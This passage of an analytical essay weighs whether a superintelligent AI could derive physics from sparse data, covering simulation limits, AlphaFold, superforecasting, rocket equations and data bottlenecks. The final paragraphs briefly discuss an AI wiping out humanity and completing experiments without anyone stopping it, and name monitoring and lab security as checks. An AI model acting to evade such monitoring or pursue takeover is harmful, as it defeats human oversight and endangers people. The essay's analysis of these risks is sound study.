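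Planets are an easy case because a few simple forces govern them. titotal, who works in computational physics, has written separately about why matter is hard to simulate. In quantum mechanics, the particles in a material don't have separate states that a program could store one by one. Even if each particle had only two possible states, a complete description of *n* particles could take 2ⁿ numbers. That is about 10¹⁵ numbers for 50 particles and about 10⁹⁰ for 300, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

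Chemists therefore use approximations. The running time of one very accurate method grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size. If a molecule takes an hour, one ten times as large takes ten million hours, or over 1,100 years. Faster methods make larger errors, and chemists often need measurements to find out how large. titotal infers that an AI would still need experiments to develop new technology.

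Some who replied to titotal thought this argument proved less than it seemed to. The difficulty of a perfect simulation matters only if the designer needs one, and a rough simulation may be enough to show which of two designs is better. An AI might also find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Finding a protein's shape by trying every possibility looked hopeless, but AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins well.

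AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, not by reasoning from the laws of physics. For a new protein it can often save months of laboratory work, but only because other people did similar work earlier. It is therefore fair evidence both that more can be inferred from existing data than people realized and that someone has to collect a lot of data first.

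### Room above human performance

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala asks whether limits on prediction, including chaos, would stop AI from becoming much more capable than people. He accepts that these limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence is a forecasting contest in which the best participants, the "superforecasters", did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

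The organizers scored forecasts by squared error, summed over both possible outcomes. A forecaster who gives 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. The superforecasters had no special access to data, so the difference came from how they used information available to everyone.

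Sotala's survey also contains evidence for the critics. Weather forecasters and chess players become real experts because they quickly find out when they are wrong. Psychiatrists and stockbrokers often don't get this quick feedback, and many do little better than beginners. In an earlier study, highly educated experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. An AI that tried to learn such a skill would also need feedback, and in some fields there may be little to learn.

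Sotala concludes that the limits on prediction don't meaningfully restrict what AI could do. This seems right for the kinds of cases he considers. But his examples are mostly about judging events in a world that forecasters already know well, whereas inventing a new material requires discovering things that nobody knows yet.

### From a likely theory to a working machine

To build a machine that works the first time, a designer must at least favour the right answer to every question on which the design depends, not just consider the right theory. Suppose there are 20 such questions and the designer is 90 per cent sure of each answer. If the answers are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the designer is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance is about 82 per cent.

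A designer who can make several attempts needs less evidence. Ten different designs, each with about a 12 per cent chance of working, would give about a 73 per cent chance that at least one works, as long as they don't share the same mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of testing many guesses at once is most convincing here. But each attempt is also an experiment that takes materials, equipment and time.

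How much evidence a technology needs depends on the technology. In 1903 the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. If air resistance and gravity are ignored, a rocket reaches the speed

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass at launch and m₁ its mass when the fuel has run out. Getting into orbit takes about 7.9 kilometres per second. With hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust can leave at 4.5 kilometres per second, the rocket needs to weigh about six times as much at launch as when empty. With gunpowder, at about 1 kilometre per second, it would have to weigh 2,700 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could tell from known laws and a few measured numbers which fuels had a chance, but he couldn't have worked out the shape of an engine that wouldn't explode.

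*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, uses Tsiolkovsky's calculations as an example and argues that hardly anyone makes similar ones for the technologies in arguments about superintelligence. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. It knows of only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder calculated that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double its solar power in a matter of weeks. Without more such estimates, neither side can say with much confidence how much experiments would slow down a superintelligence.

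Jakub Kraus takes a similar view of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). He accepts that simulation, better use of old data and faster laboratories could speed up research enormously. But he thinks the self-replicating microscopic factories in the book's story might still be very hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

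### AI research as its own laboratory

An AI doing AI research can run many of its experiments inside a data centre, without cells or telescopes, and get results as fast as the computers can produce them. Forethought, a research organization, argues that such an AI could find a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. It could then learn most jobs from data that companies could gather in a few months.

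Forethought expects a lack of data to slow this process but not to stop it. Today's models understand current AI techniques well because people have written millions of pages about them. An AI that invents a new technique has no such writing to learn from, so it may understand that technique less well than the old ones. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a more sceptical researcher, who says AI research itself consists of many skills that take real-world experience to learn. Experiments in a data centre also use computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* takes this objection seriously, but argues that better thinking can probably replace computing power in AI research more easily than it replaces equipment in other fields.

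If Forethought is right, the resulting AI would be closer to Yudkowsky's webcam reasoner than anything that exists now. But it would have reached that point by running a huge number of experiments, and "no more data than a person" still means years of seeing and touching things, which is far more than three frames.

### The discoveries of 2026

AI has recently progressed fastest in mathematics, where a proof needs no observations. Besides the Erdős conjecture that an AI disproved in May 2026, there has been a claim that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many recent claims of this kind remain unverified. Even if they are all correct, they are evidence that AI can find the consequences of known assumptions, not that it can find new facts about the world.

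Theorists already have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, which would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, but they lack measurements that would favour one of them. In an article for Science 2.0, a physicist who has helped train AI models argues that an AI could propose a better candidate and check it against everything physicists know, but could not determine by computation alone which theory is correct.

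That is probably true of quantum gravity, but not of every question about nature. If the computer contains observations that people haven't fully analysed, the answer may be in them. The physicist wants AI to work with raw data as well as published summaries, and expects it could save researchers a lot of time by rejecting bad theories.

When an AI company announces a discovery in laboratory science, the Science 2.0 article recommends asking whether the observations were in the training data and how many theories the AI tried before one fitted. It also helps to know what had already been measured, and by whom. Suppose a laboratory spends four years narrowing 1,000 possible explanations to eight, and an AI then picks the right one. The laboratory supplied about seven of the ten bits of information needed to identify it, and the AI supplied three. Those three bits may have been the hardest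 to get, and the AI may deserve a share of the credit. But the result would not be evidence that the AI could have found the explanation without the four years of measurements.

The article suggests a more demanding test, in which an AI publishes a numerical prediction about a new phenomenon before anyone has the data. If independent experiments confirmed several such predictions, this would be strong evidence that AI can infer unobserved phenomena. AI may also run the experiments one day. The physicist sees no fundamental obstacle to this, though a person or machine would still have to build the apparatus.

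### An AI with a library and a laboratory

Readers sometimes use the webcam claim to dismiss the whole case for AI risk. One commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI called it "Exhibit A" for the view that Yudkowsky overstates what intelligence alone can achieve. An estimate that looks badly wrong is a fair reason to trust someone's other estimates less, but their other arguments can still be sound.

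titotal doesn't use the apple essay this way. An AI with access to the internet, titotal points out, can learn general relativity by looking it up on Wikipedia. Such an AI could also read most of the published results of science, and people might give it control of laboratory equipment. Whether it could have inferred all this from a falling apple would make no difference to what it could do next. As another commenter on Understanding AI put it, an AI with far from perfect predictions might still be able to wipe out humanity if it were a lot better than people.

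An AI can also make up for poor predictions by reacting quickly. In the same discussion, gwern gives the example of a fusion reactor, whose hot gas is too chaotic to predict for long. Fairly simple control systems can still hold the gas in place because they measure and correct it many times a second. An AI that could observe the results of its actions might therefore need much less foresight than one that had to plan everything from three frames.

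A proof that a superintelligence could establish general relativity from webcam footage would concern a law that people already know. It wouldn't show that the AI could work out the particular facts it needed to build a new weapon, such as how an untested material behaves, or that it would want to harm anyone. Kraus points out that people could also make a takeover harder by monitoring AI systems and improving security at AI companies and laboratories. An AI that needed only 100 experiments where people would need 10,000 would still have to get those 100 done without anyone stopping it.
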